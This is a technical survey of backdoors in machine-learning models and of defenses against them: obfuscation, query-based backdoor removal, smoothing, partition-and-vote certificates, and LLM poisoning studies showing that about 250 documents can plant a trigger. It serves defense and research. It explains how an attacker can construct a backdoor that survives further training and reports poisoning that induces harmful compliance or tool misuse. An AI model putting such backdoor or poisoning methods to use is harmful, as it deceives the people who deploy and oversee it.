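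Elliptic curves have also come under suspicion for other reasons. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms (Torpey, 2026, *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws*). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, then warned that a nation state might be able to break BLS12-381, a curve with a bilinear map. His warning rests on rumors, and nobody has published an attack, according to *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (Torpey, 2026).

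The assumption behind iO concerns how quickly the problem gets harder as the curves grow, so a fast method for all such curves would refute it, but an attack on one curve would not. Such a method would leave Theorem 5.5 true as a conditional statement but remove the best-supported reason to believe its premise. The defender wouldn't automatically gain a working defense, since iO might still exist on some other basis.

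### How far is it from practical use?

Nobody can yet obfuscate a program of useful size with a security proof from well-studied assumptions. Sahai told Communications of the ACM, in *Better Security Through Obfuscation*, that the overhead of the 2020 construction was too high even to estimate. A 2016 design needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run a function that takes 80 bits and outputs 0 on every input except one. Cryptographers now consider the techniques behind that design insecure.

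By mid-2026 obfuscation had become faster, but it was still too slow to be practical. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, estimates that the conservative constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, sped up one major step by an estimated factor of at least 2^118. That step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated total running time, so nearly all of the remaining time is spent on other steps. The design also relies on new assumptions about lattices. *Machina iO*, a roadmap from the Ethereum research group PSE, set the third quarter of 2026 as the target for obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits, which it describes as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale".

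Another approach, local mixing, repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different gates that compute the same function. There is no proof that breaking it would require solving a known hard problem. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it a "wild and risky bet". Obfuscation without such proofs has a poor record. In a 2021 contest, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

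No known result requires obfuscation to add this much overhead. Lu and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, secure iO must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to some circuits with s gates. For a million gates, that is about 50,000, or 5%, if the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. Barak expects the overhead to shrink, since other cryptographic tools that began "almost comically inefficient" have improved by about 20 orders of magnitude.

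## Can a backdoor be removed without being found?

Obfuscation makes no difference to a defender who only queries the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 (published at STOC 2025) that queries are enough to remove backdoors from some kinds of function without finding them. In their simplest methods, the defender ignores the model's answer on a given input and computes a replacement from the model's answers on random inputs.

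### Correcting a faulty adder

The idea comes from the 1980s, when computer scientists looked for ways to use programs that are right on most inputs and wrong on some. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs the program three times:

1. Add u to x.
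2. Subtract u from y.
3. Add the two results.

Since u cancels out, the final result is x + y whenever all three answers are right. Each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right in at least about 55% of attempts. If the user makes 1,000 attempts with a fresh value of u each time, the majority result is wrong with probability below 1%. This works even if the program always gets 2 + 2 wrong, because for large n the user will hardly ever ask it for 2 + 2.

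The example depends on the errors falling at random. An attacker could make the program wrong on every pair of numbers that adds up to 4, which is only one pair in n. When the correct answer is 4, step 3 always adds such a pair and so fails. To resist an attacker, the user needs every query to be a random input, whatever question the user wants to answer.

A classical method for polynomials meets this requirement. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, describe it in their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of Goldwasser's co-authors. Take the linear function f(x1, x2) = 3x1 + 5x2, with all arithmetic modulo 7. The correct answer on the input (1, 2) is 13, which is 6 modulo 7. Suppose an attacker has changed the model's answer there. The defender can still recover it:

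1. Pick a random direction, for example (4, 1).
2. Query the points one step and two steps away from (1, 2) in that direction. Modulo 7, these are (5, 3) and (2, 4), and the model answers 2 and 5.
3. A linear function changes by the same amount at every step, which is 3 here. One step back from 2 gives −1, which is 6 modulo 7.

Each of the two query points is equally likely to be any of the 49 inputs. If the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs, both answers are right with probability at least 2/3, so the defender can repeat the procedure and take the most common result. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing which inputs the model gets wrong, only by making it wrong on more of them. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line, and the same 2/3 bound holds if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

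### What counts as removal?

Many different functions are accurate enough to pass the bank's test. Goldwasser and colleagues count any malicious choice among them as a backdoor, so their definition of *secure mitigation* requires the defender to make that choice irrelevant.

For each population of labeled inputs, the defender fixes a distribution of clean models without reference to the suspect model. It could be the distribution of models that honest training would produce. A method is secure if, for every suspect model with an error of at most ε0,

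- its output is nearly the same as a random draw from the clean distribution, and
- its output has an error of at most ε1, except with negligible probability.

The defender first has to specify the distribution of clean data. The defense then produces practically the same output whether the supplier is honest or malicious, as long as the models they deliver are equally accurate. Alam and Saalmann express this with a simulator, an algorithm that gives almost the same answers as the defense using only clean data. The suspect model saves the defender work but has almost no influence on the result. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the definition with differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics under which the results must look almost the same whether or not any one person contributes data.

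"Nearly the same" can have two meanings here. The stricter one uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is one in a million, the probability of any harmful outcome is at most one in a million higher than with a clean model.

For models that output a number, a weaker version requires the answer on every input to be within t of the clean answer, except with negligible probability. The attacker may still decide where in that range the answer falls. The defender can reduce this influence by rounding the answer to a grid with spacing 100t and a random starting point. Two numbers within t of each other then round to the same value at least 99% of the time, but rounding increases the possible error to about 101t.

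A clean answer can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the fraud screen flags exactly one of 1,024 tax filings. A method that ignores the suspect screen and never flags anything satisfies the definition, because no supplier can influence it and it is wrong on only one filing in 1,024, but that filing is the only one the screen was supposed to catch.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mitigation. A *global* mitigator produces a clean model, while a *local* mitigator takes one input and produces a clean answer for it. Local mitigation can need far fewer resources, but the defender has to run it again for every input.

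### What the defender can check and what it must assume

All the methods need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a small number of clean labels.

The methods also need the true labels to be close to a simple function, such as a linear one, on inputs from a known distribution. If they aren't, the security guarantee doesn't apply. A supplier of loan classifiers can't decide who repays a loan, so it is reasonable to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels. It is much less certain that repayment is close to a linear function of an applicant's details. This can be tested in some cases. For linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues point to a 2018 method by Kong and Valiant that needs few samples but makes assumptions of its own.

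### Functions made of a few large parities

The first method produces a whole clean model for yes-or-no functions on n bits. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Write each bit and each answer as +1 or −1. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, and every function is a weighted sum of parities. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 − ½x1x2x3.

The weights are the function's Fourier coefficients. A function is *τ-heavy* if every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority vote is ½-heavy. The method works as follows:

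1. Query the suspect model to find every parity with a large coefficient.
2. Set the suspect model aside. Estimate each of these coefficients from clean labeled samples, by averaging the product of the label and the parity.
3. Add up the parities with their new coefficients, and answer according to the sign of the sum.

The defender does the first step with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which searches the 2^n parities without listing them. The algorithm splits the parities into those that include the first bit and those that don't, estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, and drops any group whose sum is too small for it to contain a large coefficient. It then splits the remaining groups by the second bit, and so on. The squared coefficients of a yes-or-no function add up to 1, so only about 4/τ² groups can remain at any stage, which is 16 for the majority vote.

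The estimates need pairs of inputs that agree on every bit the search hasn't reached yet. Access to the suspect model saves a lot of work because it lets the defender choose inputs and easily create such pairs. Someone with only random examples will practically never find two that agree on 100 bits.

The proof of security compares the coefficients of the suspect model with those of the true function. If the suspect model and the true function each disagree with at most a fraction (τ/12)² of the labels, their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. For the majority vote, this allows one disagreement in 576. The four coefficients of size 1/2 remain at least 1/3 in the suspect model, and those that should be zero are at most 1/6. Whatever the attacker has done, a search with a cutoff between these values finds exactly the four correct parities.

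The attacker can influence only the list of parities, and that list is always the same. Everything else comes from clean data. The method therefore achieves the stricter form of security, with negligible total variation distance.

The approach needs this accuracy requirement because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, an average squared error of τ² lets an attacker completely erase one coefficient of size τ. No amount of querying would then reveal the missing parity, so a higher error limit would require a different approach.

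### When removal is faster than learning

The method's advantage is clearest for functions of degree log n, which are sums of parities on at most log n bits each (with logarithms to base 2). They include every function that depends on only log n bits and every decision tree of depth log n. All of them are (2/n)-heavy, so removal takes polynomial time. The learner that Goldwasser and colleagues cite uses only random examples and takes time of order n^(log n). Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples, even those that depend on only log n bits.

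For n = 1,024, log n is 10, so the known learner estimates a coefficient for each of the about 3 × 10^23 parities on at most ten bits. The defender's search narrows these down to at most about a million.

However, the proof requires the suspect model to be almost perfect. With τ = 2/1,024, the model can disagree with at most one label in about 38 million, so the proof doesn't cover the tax fraud screen, which has 90% accuracy.

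### Linear functions: extrapolating along a line

For functions that output a number, Goldwasser and colleagues give local methods that use the same idea as the modulo 7 example. Suppose a credit score is almost a linear function of n features, and the applicants are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 (or any other convex region inside it). The defender wants a clean score for the applicant x*, whom the attacker may have chosen.

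1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw a second point x' on the line that runs from x* through x to the edge of the region.
3. Query the suspect model at both points and extend the straight line through its two answers back to x*. If r and r' are the distances of x and x' from x*, the estimate is (r·f'(x') − r'·f'(x))/(r − r').
4. Discard the estimate if the two points are too close together.
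5. Repeat with fresh points and take the median of the estimates.

The difficult part is choosing x' so that it is also spread evenly over the region. Picking a uniform point on the line doesn't achieve this. If x* is the center of a 20-dimensional ball, half of the points on the line lie within half a radius of x*, but this inner ball contains only 2^−20 of the volume, about a millionth. An attacker could corrupt the whole inner ball without any noticeable loss of accuracy and spoil half of these queries.

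The correct rule picks a point at distance r from x* with probability proportional to r^(n−1), because volume grows at that rate with distance. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that x' then has exactly the same distribution as x. Each query therefore has only a small chance of hitting a corrupted input, even if the attacker chose x* and knows the method.

This rule also explains the method's main weakness, which is that it can magnify small errors in the model. In 20 dimensions with x* at the center, half of the points lie between 93.3% and 98.6% of the way to the edge, so the defender has to extend a line across nearly the whole radius from two points that are close together. If the points are at distances 0.93 and 0.98, and the model is too high by 0.001 at one and too low by 0.001 at the other, the estimate at x* is off by 0.038, or 38 times the error at either point.

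The theorem has to allow for even closer pairs. If the suspect model and a linear function are both within t/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs, then the final answer is within t of that linear function. The error can grow by a factor of 20n. For n = 20, an error of 0.001 can become 0.4, which is large for a score between −1 and 1.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n. With 3,200 pairs of points, the answer is off by more than t with probability below 0.02%. The defender needs no clean labels for this, but needs some to check the model's accuracy beforehand.

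It is hard to find a case where this method would be the best option. With 20 features, relearning a linear function takes only 21 exact labels. With a million features, relearning takes at least about a million labels, but this method would need the suspect model to be 20 million times as accurate as the answers the defender wants.

### Removing the attacker's bias

In the basic method, the attacker can still push an answer up or down within the range t. For example, a supplier could slightly raise the score of everyone in one neighborhood. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this bias under the further assumption that the noise in the true labels is independent of the input, symmetric around zero, and rarely large.

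The defender uses clean labels to measure how much the suspect model distorts the estimate along one line, then subtracts that distortion from the estimate along another line. The two distortions are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference is symmetric around zero and the attacker's influence cancels out on average.

To combine the results, the defender divides them into batches, takes the median of each batch, and averages the medians. The medians remove extreme values, and the average keeps the answer centered on the true one. The more common method, taking the median of the batch averages, doesn't work here because up to a third of the results may be arbitrary. Most batches of two or more could therefore contain an arbitrary result, and a single extreme value can ruin a batch's average.

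With this method, the expected answer on every input equals the value of the true linear function. For very large n, the error grows by a factor of n^0.9 instead of a multiple of n. The improvement has little practical value so far, because with the constants in the proof, the bound on the probability of failure falls below 1% only with more than about 10^36 clean samples.

### Polynomials and the cost of extrapolation

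For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries the suspect model at d + 1 points on the line through x*, each distributed uniformly over the region, and fits a one-variable polynomial to the answers. The fitted polynomial's value at x* is the estimate, and the defender again takes the median of many estimates. The method requires that the suspect model be badly wrong on at most a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs.

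The number of queries still doesn't depend on n, but the error can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d. The next table compares the number of queries with the number of exact labels that would determine the polynomial from scratch.

| Features n | Degree d | Exact labels needed to relearn | Error growth in removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 231 | 160 million |
| 20 | 3 | 1,771 | 12 trillion |
| 1,000 | 3 | 168 million | 1.5 × 10^18 |

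In the last row, removal would save 168 million labels. But computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so ordinary arithmetic isn't precise enough for the suspect model to meet the requirement.

Some of this growth is unavoidable for any method that recovers the true polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this with two polynomials that are almost equal on most of the ball but far apart at its center. In 100 dimensions, for example, the zero polynomial and (1 − |x|²)², where |x| is the distance from the center, differ by 1 at the center but by more than 0.01 on only about 0.5% of the ball.

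A supplier who delivers a model that always outputs 0 is then accurate to 0.01 on nearly all inputs, whichever polynomial is the true one. Without clean labels, the defender can't tell which polynomial is true, so its answer at the center is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, which is at least 50 times the original error. In general, the error unavoidably grows by a factor of n raised to a power proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues state that a more elaborate argument extends this result to defenders with random clean samples. The upper bound on the growth is about 10^21 for n = 100 and d = 4, so a much better method may be possible.

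An earlier correction method for polynomials works even if the input distribution is unknown, but its error can grow by a factor of 2^(n^O(d)). It also assumes that the model is close to the polynomial on every input, an assumption that excludes backdoors.

### Where removal can't beat learning

Each of these methods relies on a particular input distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is necessary for black-box methods, using a theorem that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009. Suppose a removal method worked for a class of yes-or-no functions under every distribution. Somebody without any suspect model could then use it to learn:

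1. Draw a large random sample with clean labels, on the order of d·log(d/ε)/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d and an error of ε.
2. Treat this sample as if it were the whole population.
3. Run the removal method on it and answer its queries from the known labels.

The resulting model is accurate on the sample, and also on the real population because the sample is large enough for the class. The learner takes only slightly more time than the removal method, so removal can't be much faster than learning from random examples.

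This argument doesn't apply to a method that works only for uniform inputs. A sample of a million inputs is very far from uniform over all 2^100 strings of 100 bits, so the learner couldn't run such a method on it. The argument also doesn't cover defenders who can read the model's description.

Even with uniform inputs, removal gains nothing over learning from clean samples alone if the function has no structure. Suppose a fair coin flip determines the label of each of the roughly one million 20-bit strings. One label then gives no information about any other, so a defender can only store the labels it has seen and guess the rest. If it makes 100,000 queries to the suspect model and draws 100,000 clean samples, it knows at most 200,000 labels. A defender without the suspect model can expect to know at least as many after drawing about 400,000 clean samples.

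Goldwasser and colleagues note that their result is similar to the obfuscation theorem of Christiano and colleagues, in which the clean function also looks random. The black-box result is much easier to prove because the defender can't read the code, so the attacker doesn't have to hide the backdoor in it.

### Why adding noise near the input isn't enough

*Randomized smoothing* is a popular defense that also queries the model many times for each answer. The defender adds random noise to each copy of the input and takes the model's most common answer. This is meant to protect against small input changes that make even a model without a backdoor give a wrong answer.

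Smoothing has a guarantee that holds for every model. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the model gives the winning answer on a fraction p of noisy copies, the smoothed answer stays the same within σ·Φ⁻¹(p) of the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is about 0.64.

This guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. An attacker can change the model's answer throughout a region around the target. Suppose the inputs fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, the target is the center, and the attacker changes every answer within 1/2 of it. This affects only about one input in a million. With σ = 0.1, about 80% of the noisy copies stay inside the changed region, so the majority vote gives the attacker's answer. The guarantee then applies to this wrong answer, which stays the same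 within about 0.08 of the target.

More noise would move the queries out of the changed region, but it would also mix ordinary inputs that should get different answers. In the extreme case, the smoothed model gives the same answer for every input. Smoothing can still remove a backdoor that affects only a region much smaller than the noise.

The extrapolation method for linear functions avoids this problem because its queries are spread over the whole ball, so each has only a one in a million chance of landing in the changed region. Using such distant inputs requires the function to be linear, whereas smoothing assumes only that similar inputs usually have the same answer.

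### Why further training carries no guarantee

A defender with some clean data might instead keep training the suspect model on it, hoping that the backdoor will fade. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight would affect the error on the training examples. If the examples contain no triggers, the weights that implement the backdoor may have no effect on the error, in which case gradient descent does not change them.

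Suppose a network's output is

c(x) + 1,000 · max(0, k(x) − 0.5),

where c is an ordinary classifier and k(x) is 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. On an ordinary input, the second term is max(0, −0.5), which is 0 and stays 0 if the weights of k change slightly. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero. Training on ordinary inputs may improve c, but after any number of steps the second term still adds 500 to the output on a trigger.

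Further training can remove the backdoor in less extreme cases. If the backdoor shares weights with the ordinary classifier, updates to the classifier may damage the backdoor too. Many training methods also shrink all weights a little at each step, which would slowly weaken the second term. But an attacker who writes the weights directly can keep the two parts separate and make the factor of 1,000 much larger.

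### How this differs from the backdoor game

In the backdoor game, the attacker chooses the input distribution and the trigger is random. The work on secure mitigation reverses these roles.

| | Backdoor game | Secure mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | The attacker chooses it | Nature determines it, and it must have a suitable form |
| Input x* | A random draw | The attacker chooses it |
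| True labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May contain noise |
| Clean labeled samples | None | Some methods use them |
| Access to the suspect model | Full description | Outputs only |
| Goal | The exact clean answer on x* | An answer that hardly depends on the supplier's choice |

Mitigation therefore covers the hand-picked triggers that the game leaves out. It also covers an attacker who studies the defense and reworks the model, because the guarantee holds for every sufficiently accurate model and every input. The defense draws new random queries each time, so the attacker can't predict them. If each answer fails with probability below 0.02%, an attacker who tries 100 triggers succeeds at least once with probability below 2%.

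This stronger protection depends on the structure of the function. The value of a linear function at x* follows from its values at other points, so the defender can compute it from random queries. A point function lacks this structure, because its zeros on other inputs don't show which input it maps to 1. Relearning and voting requires only a function class with small VC dimension, but it assumes the trigger is random.

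The linear mitigator also meets a weaker goal than the backdoor game requires. If the true labels follow a linear function for 99% of applicants and deviate from it for the rest, the mitigator gives everybody the linear score, which removes the legitimate exceptions along with the attacker's. A defender in the backdoor game has to preserve the legitimate ones.

### Can a defender give a good answer without recognizing a bad input?

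For yes-or-no models, correcting an answer and detecting a trigger are equivalent. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied whether this remains true for models that generate text or other complex outputs. They assume the trainer is honest, so the attacker, who sees the model, can only attack by sending a batch of inputs on which it fails. A detector can flag the batch as suspicious, while a mitigator can either flag it or supply its own answers.

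If every input has exactly one correct answer, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator and vice versa. To mitigate with a detector, the defender returns the model's own answers and flags whatever the detector flags. To detect with a mitigator, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with the model's and flags the batch if too many differ. The second conversion fails for generated text because two good summaries of the same article will almost always differ, so the defender would flag nearly everything.

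Gluch and Goldwasser proved that the gap is real by constructing a task in which questions have levels of difficulty. A correct answer to a question at level k is itself another question, about √k levels higher. Training on K samples lets a model answer questions up to about level K. The attack and the defense then work as follows:

1. The attacker asks the model an easy question and feeds each answer back as the next question. After on the order of √K rounds, the model reaches a question it can't answer.
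2. The attacker submits this question. Encryption hides its level, so no efficient detector can distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question.
3. The mitigator doesn't need to know the level. It uses on the order of √K fresh samples to go slightly further than the model could, which is enough to answer.

For K = 1,000,000, this means thousands of fresh samples if the hidden constant is small. Detection fails even if the detector can use many more samples than the trainer did, and the attacker needs only a constant number of samples. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

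The result supports the idea of mitigating an attack without detecting it, but it doesn't directly apply to backdoors. Gluch and Goldwasser note that when the trainer is malicious, it is no longer clear in their model that detection and mitigation are equivalent, even for tasks with one correct answer.

### From polynomials to real networks

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) give proofs but no experiments. They suggest looking for other common kinds of data with a suitable structure, and using the suspect model's weights as well as its outputs. As of Vafa's April 2026 lecture, it was still an open question how well these methods work in practice and whether a defender could usefully combine them with smoothing.

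The lecture also raised the question of whether natural language has any such structure. To protect a chatbot in the same way, a defender would have to turn a prompt into several others that each look like a random ordinary prompt, then work out the answer to the original from the chatbot's replies. For a linear function, the defender can do this with two points on a line.

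## What can a defender guarantee if the attacker can only poison the data?

If the bank trains its own classifier but buys some of the training data from outside, the attacker can no longer deliver a function of its choice. The attacker can supply examples, but the bank picks the algorithm and makes the random choices during training. The bank can also read every example, although it doesn't know which ones the attacker planted.

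### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a guarantee against an attacker who may add or remove any training examples, up to a certain number. The defender trains as follows:

1. Assign each example to one of k groups, using only the content of that example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
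2. Train one model on each group. Fix the random choices in advance, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

In the first step, the bank has to assign each example to a group without regard to the other examples. If it dealt them out in turn like playing cards, one extra example near the top of the pile would shift all the later ones into different groups and change every group.

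Suppose the bank trains 1,000 models, and 700 approve an application while 300 refuse it. Adding or removing one example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. If a model switches from approving to refusing, approval's lead of 400 falls by two, so after 199 changes approval is still at least two votes ahead. In general, if the winning answer leads the runner-up by g votes, fewer than g/2 insertions and deletions can't change the result. Altering an example counts as two changes because the altered version may belong to a different group, so the bank's vote is safe against 99 altered examples.

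The bank can calculate this number, called a certificate, without knowing whether its data are clean. If the attacker made at most 199 changes, the clean dataset is at most 199 changes away from the bank's, so models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. This argument holds for every input, including a trigger the attacker chose, and doesn't depend on the input distribution or the VC dimension. The certificate guarantees only that the poisoning didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

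The method resembles relearn-and-vote, but in relearn-and-vote the defender can use the suspect model to label as many fresh examples as it likes. Here the defender has to divide a fixed dataset, which lowers accuracy. The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column is the largest number of insertions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

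| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
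| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed about k/2 with k groups, so the defender wants many groups. But each extra group leaves less data for every model. A model can learn a fair amount about handwritten digits from fifty images, but very little about photographs.

The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can only change labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 groups, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

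### Later improvements

The original certificate assumes that a single planted example can change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the smallest number of changed labels that would change each model's vote. They then find the combination of models that would change the ensemble's result with the fewest changed labels in total. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and each of the eight would need 40 changed labels to change its vote. The attacker has to change three of those votes to force a tie, which takes 120 changed labels, whereas the original certificate for the same vote covers at most three.

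On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels certified was up to 26.5% higher with ten groups and this calculation than with 1,000 groups without it. The calculation is exact for idealized networks of infinite width, but the method has to use looser bounds for ordinary networks.

Voting also works when examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the argument to graphs, where one node may be connected to many others. The defender only needs to know how many groups a change to one node, edge or label can affect.

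Language models are harder to certify because each word influences the ones after it, so one changed vote early in an answer can alter the rest. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have all the models vote on each token (a word or part of a word) before any of them continues. They also distinguish a guarantee that poisoning can't change the answer at all from a guarantee that it can't produce a particular harmful answer. The second is often more useful, since an answer can change in many harmless ways.

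The largest test used 500 copies of a model with a billion weights, each fine-tuned on a separate group of 100 examples to choose among 150 software tools. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to cause a different tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor already in those weights could affect every vote.

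Longer answers get weaker guarantees. With human preference data split into 20 groups and one example changed, Ghitu and Wicker could certify only about the first six tokens of an answer. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to about eight. They also tested practical attacks that corrupted 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can be certified to withstand. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote, but no theorem guarantees this improvement.

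If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor. The conjecture is that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a defender with N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Voting can tolerate a number of that order because splitting the data into groups of n gives N/n competent models, and the attacker has to spoil about half of them.

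### The best possible error under targeted poisoning

For yes-or-no functions, there is a theorem of this kind about the targeted-poisoning game introduced earlier, in which the attacker knows the random target and can replace up to a fraction η of the training sample. Suppose the labels match a function in a class of VC dimension d with at least three functions, and the sample has at least 1/η examples. Hanneke and colleagues proved that

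- one learner errs on the target with probability at most 42dη, whatever the distribution, and
- every learner errs with probability at least dη/32 on some distribution (or at least 1/100, if that is smaller).

The successful learner splits its n examples into about 7ηn groups, applies the one-inclusion method to each group and takes a majority vote. Each group has at least 1/(7η) examples, so without an attack each group's prediction is wrong with probability at most 7dη. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a sixth of these votes are wrong is at most 42dη. The attacker can replace at most ηn examples, which affects at most a sixth of the groups. So with probability at least 1 − 42dη, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after the attack, and the majority is right.

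For the lower bound, the attacker again uses a shattered set. All but one of its d inputs have probability η/2 each, and coin flips determine their labels. If the target is one of these rare inputs, it appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average. With probability at least one half, it appears at most ηn times, and the attacker can then relabel every copy. The other examples contain no information about the target's label, so the learner can only guess.

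With d = 10 and an attacker who controls one example in 100,000, the lowest achievable worst-case error is between 0.0003% and 0.42%. If the bank has ten million examples, the attacker controls 100 of them, and the learner trains on 700 groups of about 14,000 examples each. More data wouldn't improve these bounds if the attacker's share stayed the same.

If the labels are noisy, the learner also has to make random choices. Suppose applicants of a certain type repay with probability one half, and the bank has 10,000 records of this type. The number who repaid will almost always be within 150 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the target's outcome and can change about 150 labels can nearly always give the wrong outcome a majority. A bank that predicts the majority outcome is then wrong almost every time, although flipping a coin would make it right half the time.

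Hanneke and colleagues proved that every learner that makes no random choices can have this problem. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid it with a learner that picks a function at random, much like the Boltzmann draw described earlier. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with its error on the training data, so changing a few labels barely alters the probabilities. They also proved that some learner achieves the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices before changing the data.

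### Why the defender can't just delete the planted examples

Voting limits the influence of planted examples without identifying them. Many other defenses treat planted examples as outliers and try to find and delete them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can find them without assumptions about the data or the attack.

Researchers added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had hats. Every altered photograph still showed a cat with the label "cat", so the same dataset could have come from a world where cats often wear hats. A detection method that uses only the dataset must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or deletes legitimate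 photographs.

Some triggers work even if no one has poisoned the model's training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". An attacker could exploit either one without poisoning anything, and a certificate wouldn't help, because models trained on clean data make the same errors.

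Each existing defense therefore depends on some assumption. Some assume that planted examples form a separate cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small, or that planted examples don't help the model on clean inputs. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that partition-and-vote also assumes that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. If only 50 examples contain a certain feature, at most 50 of 1,000 models can learn it, whether an attacker planted it or it is a real but rare sign of fraud. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with many groups is low partly because the vote ignores rare features, including real ones.

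They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, relabeled those images as one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method removes the examples with the strongest feature, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks.

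One argument for assuming that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data is that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger. That is a reason to worry about the natural feature, but it doesn't help the defender find the planted one. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature would be a natural one.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

Existing guarantees measure the attacker's power either as a fraction of the data, as in Hanneke and colleagues, or as a number of examples, as in Levine and Feizi. The difference matters for large language models because a fixed number of documents can be a tiny fraction of the data.

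In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

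Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The number of poisoned examples needed to make a model comply with harmful requests changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that affected how the model used software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these were 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. The number needed therefore depends on the behavior and the setting, but in both studies it depended little on the amount of clean data.

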